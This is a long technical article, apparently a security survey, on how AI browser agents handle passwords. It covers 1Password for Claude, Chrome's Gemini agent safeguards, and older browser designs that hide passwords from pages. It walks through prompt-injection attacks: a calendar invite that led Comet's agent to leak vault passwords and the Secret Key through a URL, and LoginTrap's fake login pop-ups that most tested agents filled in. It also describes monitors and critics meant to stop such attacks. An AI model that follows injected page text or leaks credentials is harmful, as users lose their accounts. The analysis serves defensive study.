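Zenity doesn't blame 1Password for the Comet attack. In its March announcement, Zenity (2026) says that 1Password traced the root cause to how Perplexity's browser carries out the agent's actions, and that Perplexity had addressed the problem before publication. Saying the problem had been addressed is generous to Perplexity, since Zenity's researchers were still warning that the strongest protections were off by default.

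Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, says the problem extends beyond Comet: "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." Zenity has a commercial interest in this view, because customers have more reason to buy protection from another company if browser makers can't fix the problem. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity announced $125 million in new funding in the week of its Black Hat talk, and that some of the browser makers responded to its findings by calling the behaviour intended.

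1Password took a similar position on automatic sign-in. Hall and Sen call the attack an "ecosystem-level risk" and say it bypassed none of 1Password's security controls. In February, a customer asked in *Security issue or 'feature'* (dragon1, 2026) why the extension could open the web vault without a password. An employee replied that this was an intended feature and gave nobody additional access, since anyone who can unlock the extension already has full access to the account.

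That argument works for a person at the keyboard, but it is weaker for an agent that finds the extension already unlocked. Comet's agent can't see the extension's confirmation pop-up. If the agent also can't access the extension's other windows, automatic sign-in did give it additional access, by making the vault available as a web page that it could read and click. Perplexity was responsible for an agent that followed instructions in a calendar invitation, but 1Password had chosen the default that gave that agent access to the vault.

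1Password has since added Agentic Mode, which Anthropic says locks down the extension when Claude takes control of the browser and limits Claude to the logins approved for the task.

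## 1Password for Claude: holding, filling and clearing a password

1Password released Agentic Mode on 16 July 2026 together with 1Password for Claude, which lets Claude sign in to websites with logins the user has saved in 1Password. When Claude reaches a login page, it asks for the login, the user approves, and 1Password fills in and submits the form. Claude finds out which login 1Password used but does not receive the password or the one-time code.

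*1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) calls this a "zero-exposure architecture", which slightly exaggerates, because the real password still has to enter the web page, where Claude could normally read it. The design depends on Claude not looking at the page during the fill and on 1Password leaving no password there afterwards.

1Password for Claude requires a Mac and the desktop apps and browser extensions of both Anthropic and 1Password. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta for paying Claude users, and organizations have to turn it on. It fills usernames, passwords and one-time codes, but not credit cards. According to 1Password, it doesn't support passkeys either, and it may not work on sites where people sign in through another company, such as Google.

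### Pairing and session keys

Suppose the user again asks Claude for last month's electricity bill. Before Claude can request the supplier's login, the two desktop apps have to pair, which they do once for each 1Password account.

A malicious program could pretend to be Claude and send a pairing request, so 1Password uses macOS to identify the app. Developers sign their Mac apps with a certificate from Apple, and macOS can verify the signature. 1Password accepts the request only if the app has a valid signature, is on 1Password's list of trusted partners and comes from Anthropic's Apple developer team. The user then confirms the pairing with Touch ID (the Mac's fingerprint reader) or the 1Password account password.

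Pairing doesn't give Claude any logins. Each time an agent session starts, the Claude app sends 1Password an identifier for that session, and 1Password creates cryptographic keys tied to it. Every later request must include proof of possession of those keys. If the user approves the electricity login for one session, other sessions can't use or see it.

This proof matters because the two browser extensions communicate through the browser's ordinary messaging system. 1Password assumes that any other extension might try to connect the same way, and it rejects calls that don't belong to an enrolled session.

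1Password checks which company made the app but trusts the app to identify each session. It compares this to OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with" buttons, where a website relies on another company to identify the user.

### A request that 1Password does not trust

At the login page, Claude describes what it is trying to do and can add a short reason. A hostile page may have influenced what Claude writes, so 1Password treats the whole request as an untrusted claim. 1Password uses the request to search for matching logins and shows it to the user as plain text, which can't imitate a button or one of 1Password's own windows. The text can still mislead the user. For example, a manipulated agent could write that the supplier had signed the user out.

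The 1Password desktop app then shows a prompt with the matching login already selected. The user approves it, chooses a different login, adds more logins or refuses, then confirms the choice with a fingerprint. The prompt is outside the browser, so a browser agent can't click it. An agent that controlled the whole desktop still wouldn't have the user's fingerprint.

Suppose Claude asks for the electricity login while it is on an attacker's page. The user might well approve, since the request looks right. Approval would release the password to 1Password's own extension, but 1Password fills a login only into a page that matches the websites saved with that login, so the attacker's page would get nothing. The same check applies if the user searches the prompt for a login that 1Password didn't suggest.

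How many approvals a long task needs is less clear. 1Password promises that there are no standing approvals and that each new session requires a new prompt. Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* reports that Claude can work across several sites without a prompt at each step. Both can be true, because one approval can cover several logins and lasts until the session ends. Claude can probably also have the same login filled twice in a session on one approval, since there would otherwise be little reason to keep the approval active.

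That would be looser than the principle 1Password sets out for its business products. In ITPro's *AI agents are creating new identity security risks*, the company argues that authority should be confirmed "every time a credential or secret is used".

### Staging in the browser extension

After approval, 1Password's desktop app sends the login to 1Password's browser extension through a relay on the same computer. The app and the extension encrypt everything they send each other, using a protocol based on Noise, a framework for building secure channels in which both ends prove their identity and agree on fresh keys. The relay can't read or alter the contents, and the password doesn't pass through 1Password's or Anthropic's servers.

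The extension encrypts the login with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering, and holds the login until Claude needs it. 1Password derives the keys from the session's secrets and keeps the encrypted login only in memory. Unlike simpler designs, this leaves no secrets file for a coding assistant to open and no copy on the clipboard.

The extension destroys everything it has staged when one of these things happens:

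- Claude signals that its task is complete.
- The browser closes.
- Nine hours have passed since the approval, at most.

The nine-hour limit is a backstop, much longer than the few seconds a login takes. It should matter only when the completion signal never arrives, perhaps because the Claude app has crashed. Even then, until the limit expires, the staged login works only for its own session and only on matching websites.

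The encryption probably protects less than its name suggests, because the extension has to decrypt the password to fill it, and in normal use an unlocked 1Password extension can fill any login in the vault. Separate keys for each session mainly prevent one session from accessing another's logins and make leftover data unreadable once the keys are gone. They wouldn't stop malware that could read the extension's memory during a fill.

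An item that stays usable for hours presumably needs the seed for generating one-time codes, since a single code would soon expire. If so, the extension holds both factors together, as Browser Use does when a developer saves a seed next to a password.

While the login is staged, Claude can list the items the user approved and see each one's title, username or email address, and saved websites. Those details enter Claude's context and reach Anthropic. They are usually harmless, but someone who saved the private address of an administration page with a login might not expect to share it. 1Password records every approval in the account's item usage history, so the user can later check what it released.

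### The fill window

1Password acknowledges that the fill is the one moment when the password exists in the page. It handles that moment as follows:

1. Claude asks 1Password's extension to fill one of the approved logins.
2. Claude stops reading and tracking the page.
3. The extension checks that the page matches the websites saved with the login. It then enters the username and password and submits the form.
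4. The extension verifies that the submission happened. If it didn't, the extension clears every value it filled.
5. The extension reports success or failure, and Claude starts reading the page again.

The table shows who has what at each stage. The extension column covers only what 1Password has released to this session.

| Stage | Claude | 1Password's extension | The page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing and enrolment | No login details; its software has the session's keys | No login | Not open yet |
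| Request | The website's address and its own stated reason | No login | An empty form |
| After approval | The login's title, username and saved websites | The encrypted login | An empty form |
| Fill and submission | The same details, and no view of the page | The login, decrypted for the fill | The real username and password |
| After a successful submission | A success status, and the page again | The encrypted login | Normally the account page |
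| After a failed submission | A failure status, and the page again | The encrypted login | A cleared form |
| End of the task | The login's details, still in the conversation | Nothing | Usually a signed-in account |

The pause depends on Anthropic's software. 1Password's extension can fill and clear a form, but it generally cannot stop another extension from reading a page the user has given that extension permission to read. If Claude's extension kept sending the page to the model during the fill, the password could enter the model's context even if 1Password's extension worked correctly.

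This is still much better than asking the model not to read the page during the fill. The pause is presumably part of the extension's code, in which case hostile text can't persuade the model to skip it, and the model has nothing to read until the pause ends. A more realistic worry is an ordinary bug, such as a page reading that starts just before the fill and finishes during it.

Claude's separate desktop-control feature can also take screenshots of browser windows, and neither company says whether the pause covers that feature. If it doesn't, a screenshot could capture a one-time code in a visible box.

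Browserless runs the browser itself and can lock the session, so it needs less cooperation from the agent than 1Password, which can't lock a session in a browser on the user's own Mac.

### When the website rejects the password

Clearing the form after a failed submission removes one of the easiest read-back routes. However, a submission can succeed when the login fails.

If the user changed the supplier's password but forgot to update 1Password, the website will reject the old one. On an older website, submitting the form loads a new page with an empty password box. Many newer sites send the login in the background and show "wrong password" above the same form, with the rejected password still in the box. Clearing the box only when the form fails to submit would leave the password there, because this form was submitted. The rejected password may still be valuable, because the user may also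 use it on another site.

Another 1Password safeguard may cover this case. Cohen and Culea say that after autofill, 1Password checks that no secrets are exposed on the page, and Engadget describes a scan after every fill. A scan that looked at form fields would find the rejected password, but neither source explains what the scan looks for or what 1Password does when it finds something.

In the FAQ for its newer agent product, 1Password instead says it removes the credential once the website accepts the login. That would clear the password even when a site signs the user in without reloading the page and leaves the old form hidden in the DOM. This wording doesn't mention a rejected login either.

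A check right after the fill also can't cover pages that Claude opens later. If the supplier's account settings page displays the password in plain text, Claude can read it there. Playwright and Browser Use would redact a known password from the page's text, but 1Password doesn't describe doing so.

### Agentic Mode and the Comet attack

Agentic Mode removes 1Password's suggestions, save prompts and notifications from any tab the agent controls, so the agent can use only the logins the user has approved for the task. Otherwise, Claude could click the suggestion that 1Password normally shows under a password box, which would trigger an ordinary autofill with no pause or cleanup, and read the password once it appeared in the field.

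Agentic Mode starts automatically when a compatible agent takes over, even if the user has never set up 1Password for Claude. 1Password's documents differ on its scope. The security description limits it to the agent's tab, but the setup guide says the user can't use the extension to sign in to other websites either until they close Claude's tab group. The broader restriction would be inconvenient, but it would leave the agent fewer ways around it.

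The table compares the steps of the attack Zenity Labs demonstrated on Comet with what Agentic Mode does now, assuming it recognizes the agent.

| Step in the Comet attack | Would Agentic Mode stop it? |
|---|---|
| A calendar invitation gives the agent hostile instructions | No |
| The extension signs the agent in to the vault on 1Password's website | Yes, since August 2026 |
| The agent reveals a password in the vault | Only by preventing the automatic sign-in; a vault the user has already opened stays readable |
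| The extension fills in the current account password so the agent can change it | Not without the user's approval |
| The agent reads the Secret Key in the recovery document | Only by stopping an earlier step |
| The agent opens a web address that contains the stolen data | No |

*1Password in the browser 8.12.32* (1P_SimonH, 2026) lists the block on automatic sign-in among the changes released on 11 August, almost four weeks after the launch. Hiding the extension's interface alone may not have been enough, because the website could start the automatic sign-in without the agent clicking anything in the extension.

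The August release also blocks users from pasting their Secret Key into a website. That protects people who fall for a phishing page, but it wouldn't have stopped Comet's agent, which put the key in a web address and opened it.

Agentic Mode has to recognize the agent, because an agent it doesn't recognize would see the normal extension. Cohen and Culea say that it supports agents other than Claude, but they don't name them. Hall and Sen's advice to lock the extension before browsing untrusted content doesn't depend on recognizing the agent, because a locked extension can't fill anything for anyone.

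Cohen and Culea explain Agentic Mode in general terms, as protection against an agent that tries to use the extension itself. They don't present it as a response to the Comet attack.

### Four risks that 1Password accepts

1Password lists four risks that the design doesn't remove, including a compromised Mac. Someone who can run code as an administrator, or simply as the same user, may be able to interfere with the protections. Some agents, such as Claude Code, can run shell commands under the user's account, so a hijacked coding agent on the same Mac would fall outside what 1Password promises to stop. Stealing a staged password might still not be easy.

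The company also relies on the Claude app after pairing. It says a compromised app could send false requests, but the user would still have to approve each release. Approval gives less protection during the fill window. If the compromised software included Claude's browser extension, it could wait for a login the user wanted, ignore the pause and copy the password from the form.

Once 1Password fills the form, the website and every script running in the page can also read the password. Cohen and Culea write that "your credentials never leave 1Password", which can't be literally true, because 1Password enters the password into someone else's page. Submitting the form right away shortens the exposure, but a malicious script can react as soon as the field changes. Preventing that would require keeping the real password out of the page.

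The last accepted risk, and the one most users are likely to meet, is what the agent does after signing in. In one of Cohen and Culea's examples, a business owner asks Claude for a summary of revenue in Stripe, a payments service. The owner approves one login for that purpose, but the same login may also allow refunds and the creation of API keys. 1Password's prompt controls whether Claude can use the login, but not what Claude does in the account afterwards.

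The session can also outlast the approval. Anthropic and 1Password both say that access ends when the task is complete, but they mean access to the saved login. The website has also given the browser a session cookie, and nothing in 1Password's description suggests that 1Password signs the user out. If Claude returns to Stripe the next day and the cookie still works, it won't reach a login page, so 1Password won't ask for approval. Signing out at the end of a sensitive task, or using an account with fewer permissions, would reduce this risk more than a better way of filling the form.

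### From Browserbase to 1Password for Agents

1Password for Claude was 1Password's second system of this kind. Wang announced the first, Secure Agentic Autofill, in October 2025. It worked with Director, a no-code tool for automating web tasks from Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents on remote servers. In *Securing AI-driven browser workflows with Browserbase and 1Password*, 1P_Blake (2025) told customers that Secure Agentic Autofill was optional and didn't affect normal use of the 1Password extension. Browserbase said early users had to install a test version of the extension called 1Password Nightly.

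The basic idea was already in place. The agent asked, a person approved, and 1Password filled the form through an encrypted channel, but the extension that filled it ran in the remote browser. Wang says Browserbase can't see or change anything in the user's vault without approval. Still, the decrypted password has to appear in the form, in a browser on Browserbase's servers, and whoever runs a browser can in principle read its pages.

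The Claude version moved the whole process onto the user's Mac. 1Password also published much more detail about this version, including the session keys, the nine-hour limit and the cleanup after a failed submission.

On 22 October 2026, the company announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the approach to several personal assistants. Clubic's *1Password s'ouvre aux agents IA mais snobe Google et Microsoft* quotes 1Password's John Torrey as saying that it builds on the Claude integration to support agents that don't depend on the user's desktop computer. Each agent proves its identity with its own digital key, and the user approves the request on their own device.

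| | Browserbase, October 2025 | 1Password for Claude, July 2026 | 1Password for Agents, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's browser runs | A remote server | The user's Mac | Not tied to the user's desktop computer |
| How 1Password identifies the agent | It checks that it is pairing with Director's website | It checks the Mac app's signature, then issues session keys | The agent has its own digital key |
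| When the user approves | When the agent requests a login | For each request, with access lasting until the session ends | Varies by agent |
| First supported agents | Browserbase Director | Claude | Meta's Muse and SpaceXSI's Grok Bot |
| Who could use it at launch | 1Password customers who use Browserbase | Individual, family and business customers | Individual and family customers |

The check on Director's website comes from 1Password's developer documentation, which also promised detailed audit logs for later.

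The launch announcement named some agents that did not have the feature yet. Muse and Grok Bot were due to receive it within days. TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* lists ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet as "coming soon". Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026) adds Townie, Town's assistant, to that group. 1Password (2026) names nine more partners, including Browserbase, Browser Use and Perplexity. Accounts on 1Password's European and Canadian sites were excluded at first.

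Other agents may not get the protections described for Claude, because 1Password warns that these vary between integrations, according to Clubic. The launch announcement doesn't mention a pause in the agent's reading or a limit on how long an approved login stays available. Both safeguards matter more when the agent runs on a company's servers than on the user's Mac, because the company running the agent may also control the browser that receives the password.

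1Password also overstates the benefits of the design. Its product chief, Aashish Tripathi, says an agent should be able to work "without getting permanent access to everything behind the account". An approval that expires does prevent permanent use of the saved login, but the agent can still do whatever the account allows while it is signed in, as the company acknowledges in its FAQ.

### No published independent test

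No outside researcher appears to have published a test of 1Password for Claude or 1Password for Agents. Almost everything known about how they work comes from 1Password and its partners. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* concluded in July that it "remains to be seen" whether the approach withstands prompt injection. It also cites CNET's Joe Supan, who would normally be very wary of giving an agent access to a password manager but thought the guardrails looked good, especially the biometric approval. Supan gives an informed opinion of the design but doesn't report trying to break it.

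Guy Fischman submitted a report on automatic sign-in through the company's bug bounty program, and Zenity attacked Claude in Chrome through the user's mailbox. Neither tested whether Claude can read a password that 1Password has just filled.

A researcher could test the system without access to any source code by saving a made-up login for a test website, asking Claude to sign in, and searching everything Claude received for the password, its common encodings and the one-time code. In different trials, the website could reject the login without reloading the page, delay the submission for half a minute, or move the password into a visible box as soon as 1Password fills it in. Each trial would need many repetitions, because a timing error in the pause might expose the password only once in several hundred logins.

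## LoginTrap: signing in on the wrong page

An agent can give away a password it has never seen if it chooses the website where other software enters the password. To steal the password, an attacker only has to influence the agent's choice of website.

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested how easily a web page can get an agent to sign in where it shouldn't. The attack adds a login to tasks that usually don't need one, such as looking up information or comparing products. In Malla and Siby's Vault Mirage attack, by contrast, the agent reached a fake Amazon sign-in page because the user had asked it to follow a link.

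### A login the task doesn't need

The attacker in this study controls a copy of a real web page and the login page it leads to. The attacker doesn't know the user's task, the model, the agent software or its safety instructions, and can't alter the agent or see its reasoning, so the same copy has to work on any agent that visits it.

Suppose the user asks an agent to find the cheapest tariff on the electricity supplier's website, and the agent ends up on a copy at a different address. The attack then goes as follows:

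1. The copy looks like the original apart from a pop-up, which presents signing in as a normal step before the visitor can continue. The pop-up also has a close button.
2. The agent adds the login to its plan and clicks through to the login page.
3. The login page describes the supplier's service, so the request fits what the agent has just read.
4. The agent fills in the form, and the attacker receives the details.

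The pop-up itself doesn't ask for private information, because a direct request would make the attacker's purpose more obvious. A language model writes the message for each page from that page's content, and the attacker's software first tests drafts on stand-in models.

A real attacker would also have to get the agent to the copy, perhaps through a link in an email or a search result. The experiment did not test that step.

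### What the agents did

Guo and colleagues copied 80 real pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service websites, and paired them with 1,175 web tasks from the existing Mind2Web collection. For each run, they recorded whether the agent clicked the fake login and whether it then entered sensitive information in the fake form. They didn't require the agent to submit the form, which is fair because the attacker's page can read a filled field before submission.

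The first tests used GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in Browser Use. On average, the agents clicked the fake login in 93% of runs and entered sensitive information in 86%, though they could have avoided the attack by closing the pop-up.

The researchers then kept GPT-4o as the model and compared three agent programs: Browser Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern. The agents clicked the fake login in 84% to 94% of runs, depending on the program, and entered sensitive information in 68% to 89%. Skyvern has a separate component that checks the agent's progress. Guo and colleagues suggest this component may even have helped the attacker, because once the login was part of the plan, the checks kept the agent working on it.

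They explain the differences between models in a similar way. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 filled in the form most consistently once they had opened it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left it incomplete, stopped early or went back to the user's task. If this is right, improving a model's ability to finish tasks also makes it better at finishing the attacker's. All four models are about a year old or older. Newer ones resist hostile text better but are also more persistent, so it is hard to guess how they would do.

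Guo and colleagues also tried each page nine times, running three tasks three times each. With Browser Use, every page succeeded at least once against every model. This adds little to the 86% success rate, because if attempts were independent, all nine would fail on only about one page in 48 million. With Skyvern and LiteWebAgent, a few pages never succeeded. Even at a success rate of 68%, nine failures in a row would happen by chance on only about one page in 28,000, so something about those pages probably interfered with the agent.

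The researchers tried defences in the wording of the task, the agent's system prompt, and the supervision of its actions. These reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them. Guo and colleagues recommend that an agent check whether the user's task needs a login, as well as whether the page looks suspicious. This is good advice because the copied pages had few other warning signs.

### Which results apply to unreadable passwords

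Guo and colleagues put invented sensitive details in the background information that came with each task, much as a user might paste a password into the chat, so the agents could read what they gave away. The 86% therefore measures how often an agent typed out something from its own context. A write-only design removes the password from that context.

The 93% applies much more directly, because an agent decides to click a login button before anyone enters a password. Hiding the password gives it no reason to decide differently. The table shows what this means for different designs. The first row comes from the experiment, and the others are inferences.

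| How the agent gets the password | Does it open the fake login page? | Does the attacker get the password? |
|---|---|---|
| In the task, as readable text | Yes, in 93% of runs on average | The agent entered sensitive information in 86% |
| As a placeholder that works on every website | Probably about as often | Probably about as often, if the agent uses the placeholder |
| Through software that fills only on the genuine site's origin | Probably about as often | No, as long as the origin check works |

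The second row is the design that Mudryi and colleagues attacked in Browser Use. LoginTrap suggests that an attacker could succeed with just a plausible login page, without telling the agent to gather secret names.

Origin binding protects only the secrets that the software controls. An agent that books a trip needs the user's name, email address and phone number in its context, and it can still type those into a fake form.

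The experiment is less informative about how agents respond to suspicious web addresses, because the researchers hosted the copies in a local test environment. In a real attack, the agent might notice a misspelled domain or trust a convincing one.

### What a saved address can and can't catch

Origin binding would prevent the supplier's login from being filled in on the copy, however convincing the agent found the page. Password managers have long protected people in the same way. Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2008) described protection from phishing pages as one of password managers' two main security benefits.

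This protection depends on the saved address being right. If someone once signed in on a phishing page and let the browser save the login, their password manager would have the attacker's address. A company may also let its domain expire, and the next owner's site would then match every login saved for the old one. The software also has to read addresses correctly, which Browser Use's domain check once failed to do.

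Even a correct address doesn't help if an attacker has broken into the genuine site and put a fake login form there.

After a refusal, the agent may also tell the user that it couldn't sign in and ask for the password. People who are used to password managers failing on badly built forms might copy it over by hand, and then nothing checks the page's address against the saved one. A better error message would name both websites, so the user could see that the login belongs to a different site.

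### Whether a person would notice

Asking the user before each login can catch attacks that origin binding misses. For example, a user might ask only for a weather forecast, but hostile text gets the agent to try to sign in to the user's real shop account. Origin binding allows the login because the address is correct, but the user might question why the agent needs a shop account.

User approval works less well when the login sounds reasonable. The agent in a LoginTrap attack has read that visitors must sign in to see the tariffs, and it would honestly repeat this to the user. If the user sees only that explanation, they are judging the attacker's story with less evidence than the agent had. 1Password's prompt treats the agent's stated reason as untrusted, but the user still has to decide whether to believe it.

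The prompt should therefore show facts that the page can't influence, such as the website's actual address, the address saved with the login, and the user's original request in their own words. The website's address is the most useful for spotting phishing, while the original request matters more when the site is genuine but the login is unnecessary.

### How Chrome's agent signs in

Google Chrome combines a password manager, a request for permission and limits on where the agent can go. Its assistant, Gemini in Chrome, carries out tasks on websites through its auto browse feature. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the agent asks the user for permission before Chrome signs in through Google Password Manager, and that the model has no direct access to stored passwords.

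Google's current help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, similarly says that the password manager doesn't share passwords with Gemini. Both statements are about stored passwords, and neither explains what the model can read in a login form after Chrome has filled it. 1Password has Claude stop reading the page at that point.

Chrome's permission request relies less on the agent's explanation than 1Password's does. Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, publishes the format of the message behind this request. For each possible login, the message contains an ID number, a username and the website. The reply contains the number of the login the user picked. The message has no field for the password or for a reason written by the model, so the user must judge the request mainly by the website.

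By default, the permission covers one login. According to comments in Chromium's code, the agent can reuse the chosen login within the same task, for sites that split signing in into several steps. The code looks up the earlier choice by exact origin. If an optional switch is on, Chromium also accepts "strongly affiliated" sites, which a separate service identifies as belonging together. This would spare users a second prompt when a company's login moves between two of its domains, but Chrome would then depend on that service's list being correct.

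Chrome also tries to keep the agent off fake websites. Chromium can stop the agent from acting on a page for reasons such as a lookalike domain, a warning from Google's Safe Browsing service, or an address that is a number instead of a name. According to Chromium's *"Lookalike" Warnings in Google Chrome*, the browser finds lookalikes by comparing an address with those of popular websites and sites the user has visited. That could catch a misspelled version of the electricity supplier's address, even if the supplier is small. This check would miss a copy whose address doesn't resemble any of those sites.

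A second Gemini model, the *User Alignment Critic*, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It receives information about the action but not the unfiltered page, much like the checker that Shapira and colleagues proposed. It seems well suited to stopping LoginTrap, since signing in is an odd step towards reading a public list of tariffs. But many genuine sites hide their prices behind a login, and a trap is hard for the critic to distinguish from these without the unfiltered page.

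Guo and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash in Browser Use, without Chrome's critic, password manager or site checks. Their results for that model therefore don't show how often the attack would work on Gemini in Chrome.

### Where leaked data can go

Like the agent in the Do Browser attack, Chrome's agent could carry information between websites that the same-origin policy keeps apart. Chrome's answer is what Parker calls *Agent Origin Sets*. For each task, the browser keeps two lists:

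- *Read-only* origins, whose content the model may receive.
- *Read-writable* origins, where the agent may also click and type.

A gating function, which doesn't see untrusted web content, decides whether each site the agent proposes is relevant to the task. If a frame, such as an advertisement, comes from an origin that isn't on either list, the model doesn't receive it.

Suppose the user asks Gemini to find a cheaper electricity tariff. The supplier's website is on the agent's read-only list, a comparison site is on its read-writable list, and the user's webmail is open in another tab. An attacker posts a review on the comparison site instructing the agent to copy the latest email to the attacker's website. The agent can't read the email because the webmail site is on neither list, and it can't type anything on the attacker's website.

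The lists thus allow website data to leak only from the listed sites, and only to a site where the agent may type. Chrome separately restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones. That would block the trick used against Comet, where the agent put a stolen password in an address and opened it.

The agent could still copy the user's home address from the supplier's website into a public review on the comparison site, where the attacker could read it. The lists also don't help much against LoginTrap itself. The gating function checks whether a site is relevant, and a good copy of the supplier's site will look relevant to a question about tariffs. Once the copy is on the writable list, the agent can type on it. Instead, matching the saved login to the website's address keeps the stored password off the page.

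A page could load another site between the browser's check and the agent's click. Chromium's code compares the origins again before the agent acts, and cancels the action if they differ. But several of the navigation checks in that code can be switched on or off, so the public code alone doesn't show which ones are active in a given copy of Chrome.

### What has changed since December 2025

Parker wrote that Chrome had first introduced a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list. This version still limits where the agent can type, but it gives no special treatment to sites the agent only needs to read. In August, Berschadski (2026) described the limits again in *Future Mode Part 2* as restricting the agent to sites relevant to the task, without mentioning a separate read-only list. The current help page doesn't mention one either.

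Permission to sign in can now last beyond a single task. Chrome's settings include a list called "Gemini can sign in for you", which shows the sites where the user has allowed automatic sign-in and lets them remove any. This doesn't help a phishing site, which isn't on the list. But Gemini can sign in to the listed sites without asking the user, so hostile text could cause an unnecessary login there. The critic would still check the action, and Google says Gemini aims to ask before certain later steps, such as sending messages.

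Gemini Spark, another Google agent, gained a direct connection to Chrome shortly before Berschadski's August article. It can use sites the user is signed in to, connected apps such as Google Workspace and, with permission, logins from Google Password Manager. Parker says Chrome checks data from tools separately because the origin lists cover only websites. In the tariff example, an email could therefore reach the model through a connected app even though the webmail site is on neither list. Google advises users to be especially watchful when they use connected apps in the same chat.

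Spark may switch to a remote browser if the user's computer is unavailable. If it reaches a login page there, the task pauses until the user takes over and signs in. This keeps the password from the agent but could make phishing easier. The request to sign in comes from the user's own assistant, in the middle of a task they started, and if they type the password by hand, no software checks the site's address against a saved one. The user should check the address as carefully as they would after clicking a link in an email.

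Google is also testing a way for agents to sign in without a separate password for each website. *Intent to Experiment* (Goto, March 2026) proposed letting agentic browsers use *federated* accounts, the kind used by "Sign in with Google" buttons. Google planned to run the experiment in desktop Chrome versions 148 to 154, for agentic browsing only. Software has to recognize the right button on each website. When it detects a mistake, the browser stops the agent and lets the user take over.

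Federated sign-in works well against phishing. A fake website would normally receive only a proof of identity issued for that website, which shouldn't work anywhere else. It might also get the user's name and email address, but not a password. However, websites have to support federated sign-in, and the electricity supplier may still accept only a password.

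## A modified Firefox: swapping in the password after the page

1Password, Chrome and Browser Use put the real password into the web page, where the site's scripts can read it. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts. A research version of Firefox avoids the problem by filling the form with a *nonce*, a random value used once, and replacing it with the password after the request has left the page. Browser Use also has placeholders, but it replaces them with the real password before typing into the page.

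This method was designed to protect people from malicious scripts and browser extensions, and it wasn't tested with AI agents. It matters for agents because the page never contains the password, so an agent can't read it there.

### A proposal from 2014

Browsers' built-in password managers often fill in a login form as soon as the page loads. *Protecting Users Against XSS-based Password Manager Abuse* (Stock and Johns, 2014) showed how an attacker could exploit this through *cross-site scripting* (XSS), where a flaw in a website lets the attacker's script run in its pages. The script can then read the password field.

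Five of the six browsers Stock and Johns tested would fill in a site's saved password on any of its pages that had a text box and a password box. A malicious script could create such a form, wait for the browser to fill it, and send the password to an attacker. Stock and Johns found login forms on 2,143 popular websites and judged 1,850 of those sites (86.3%) potentially vulnerable.

They observed that only the website's server needs the password. Their Firefox extension kept the real passwords in its own storage, while the browser's password manager filled in a nonce. When the user submitted the form, the extension searched the outgoing request for the nonce and replaced it with the password. It did this only if the request was going to the saved origin and the field had its saved name.

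The method fails on websites that change the password before sending it. Scripts read the password field on 325 of the sites, but most only checked things like the password's length. Stock and Johns found 30 sites that would not work with their extension. Of these, 24 changed the password first, nearly always by *hashing* it (running it through a one-way calculation). The other 6 sent it in the web address, where a script on the next page could read it, so the extension left the nonce there.

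The browser was a bigger obstacle, because the extension had to change the *body* of a request, the part that carries the form's contents. Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2024) report in *Passwords Are Meant to Be Secret* that older versions of Firefox, Safari and Internet Explorer allowed this, but lost the ability when they adopted Chromium's extension model, which lets an extension read the body but not change it. Developers had asked Chromium to allow changes as early as 2011. In 2018, a Firefox user, adelphia, asked Mozilla for the same thing in *WebRequest*, a report that Mozilla closed as a duplicate of an earlier request.

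### When Chrome hid passwords from web pages

Browser makers also tried an approach of their own. W3C's *Credential Management Level 1* (2016), a draft from the organization that sets web standards, let a page send a password that its scripts couldn't read:

1. The page asked the browser for a saved login, and the user normally chose one from a list.
2. The browser gave the page an object that contained the username but hid the password.
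3. The page passed this object to `fetch()`, the standard function for sending requests.
4. Just before the request went out, the browser wrote the password into its body.

The browser sent the password only to the same site, including its subdomains, and didn't automatically follow redirects, which could have taken the password elsewhere. This was close to write-only injection, with the page's scripts in the agent's place.

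W3C acknowledged that a malicious script could send the password to another part of the same website that displayed whatever it received. The draft made this easier by letting the page choose the name of the password field, so a script could call it `query` and send it to the site's search page. West (2015), a Google engineer working on the draft, still considered the design an improvement. Without it, a malicious script could show a fake login form and wait for the user to type the password. The design meant that the attacker also needed a page on the server that repeated submitted data, which West called "a significantly higher bar".

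Google dropped the protection in Chrome 60, in 2017. Chrome for Developers' *Latest updates to the credential management API* explains that developers couldn't use the hidden password if their servers expected it to be hashed or sent as JSON, a common data format. Google had also found that hiding the password prevented fewer attacks than it had hoped. The Chromium Projects' *Recent Changes to the Credential Management API* says that exposing passwords to scripts does not improve security but does not significantly worsen it.

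David Ross, who was reviewing the proposal in *Intent to Implement and Ship* (Wilken, 2017) for security at Google, objected at first. He pointed out that some websites have no page that repeats submitted data, and that on those sites the change would give a malicious script a password it might not otherwise get.

Dominic Battré, also of Google, replied that a script could already create a login form and wait for Chrome's password manager to fill it. Hiding the password in one place therefore added little security, while the restrictions discouraged websites from using the API. Ross accepted that the change was reasonable for Chrome, since Chrome already put passwords where scripts could read them.

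Battré was right about Chrome as it worked then, but the same facts were also a good reason to fix autofill, as Stock and Johns had proposed three years earlier. In the current version of W3C's *Credential Management Level 1*, scripts can still read the password.

### One login in the modified browser

In *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), Gautam, Yadav and colleagues brought back the nonce and moved the swap into the browser. They modified Firefox 107 and Bitwarden, an open-source password manager. Bitwarden controls whether a password is released, and Firefox puts it into the request. Most websites don't have to change anything.

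Suppose a user called Ana has the password `Plum&Tin=482` for the electricity supplier, saved for the invented address `https://supplier.example`. Bitwarden generates the nonce `k7Qw2mXr9Tz4`. The login then goes as follows:

1. Bitwarden enters `k7Qw2mXr9Tz4` in the password box. It remembers the page, the nonce, the saved login and the field's name, `password`.
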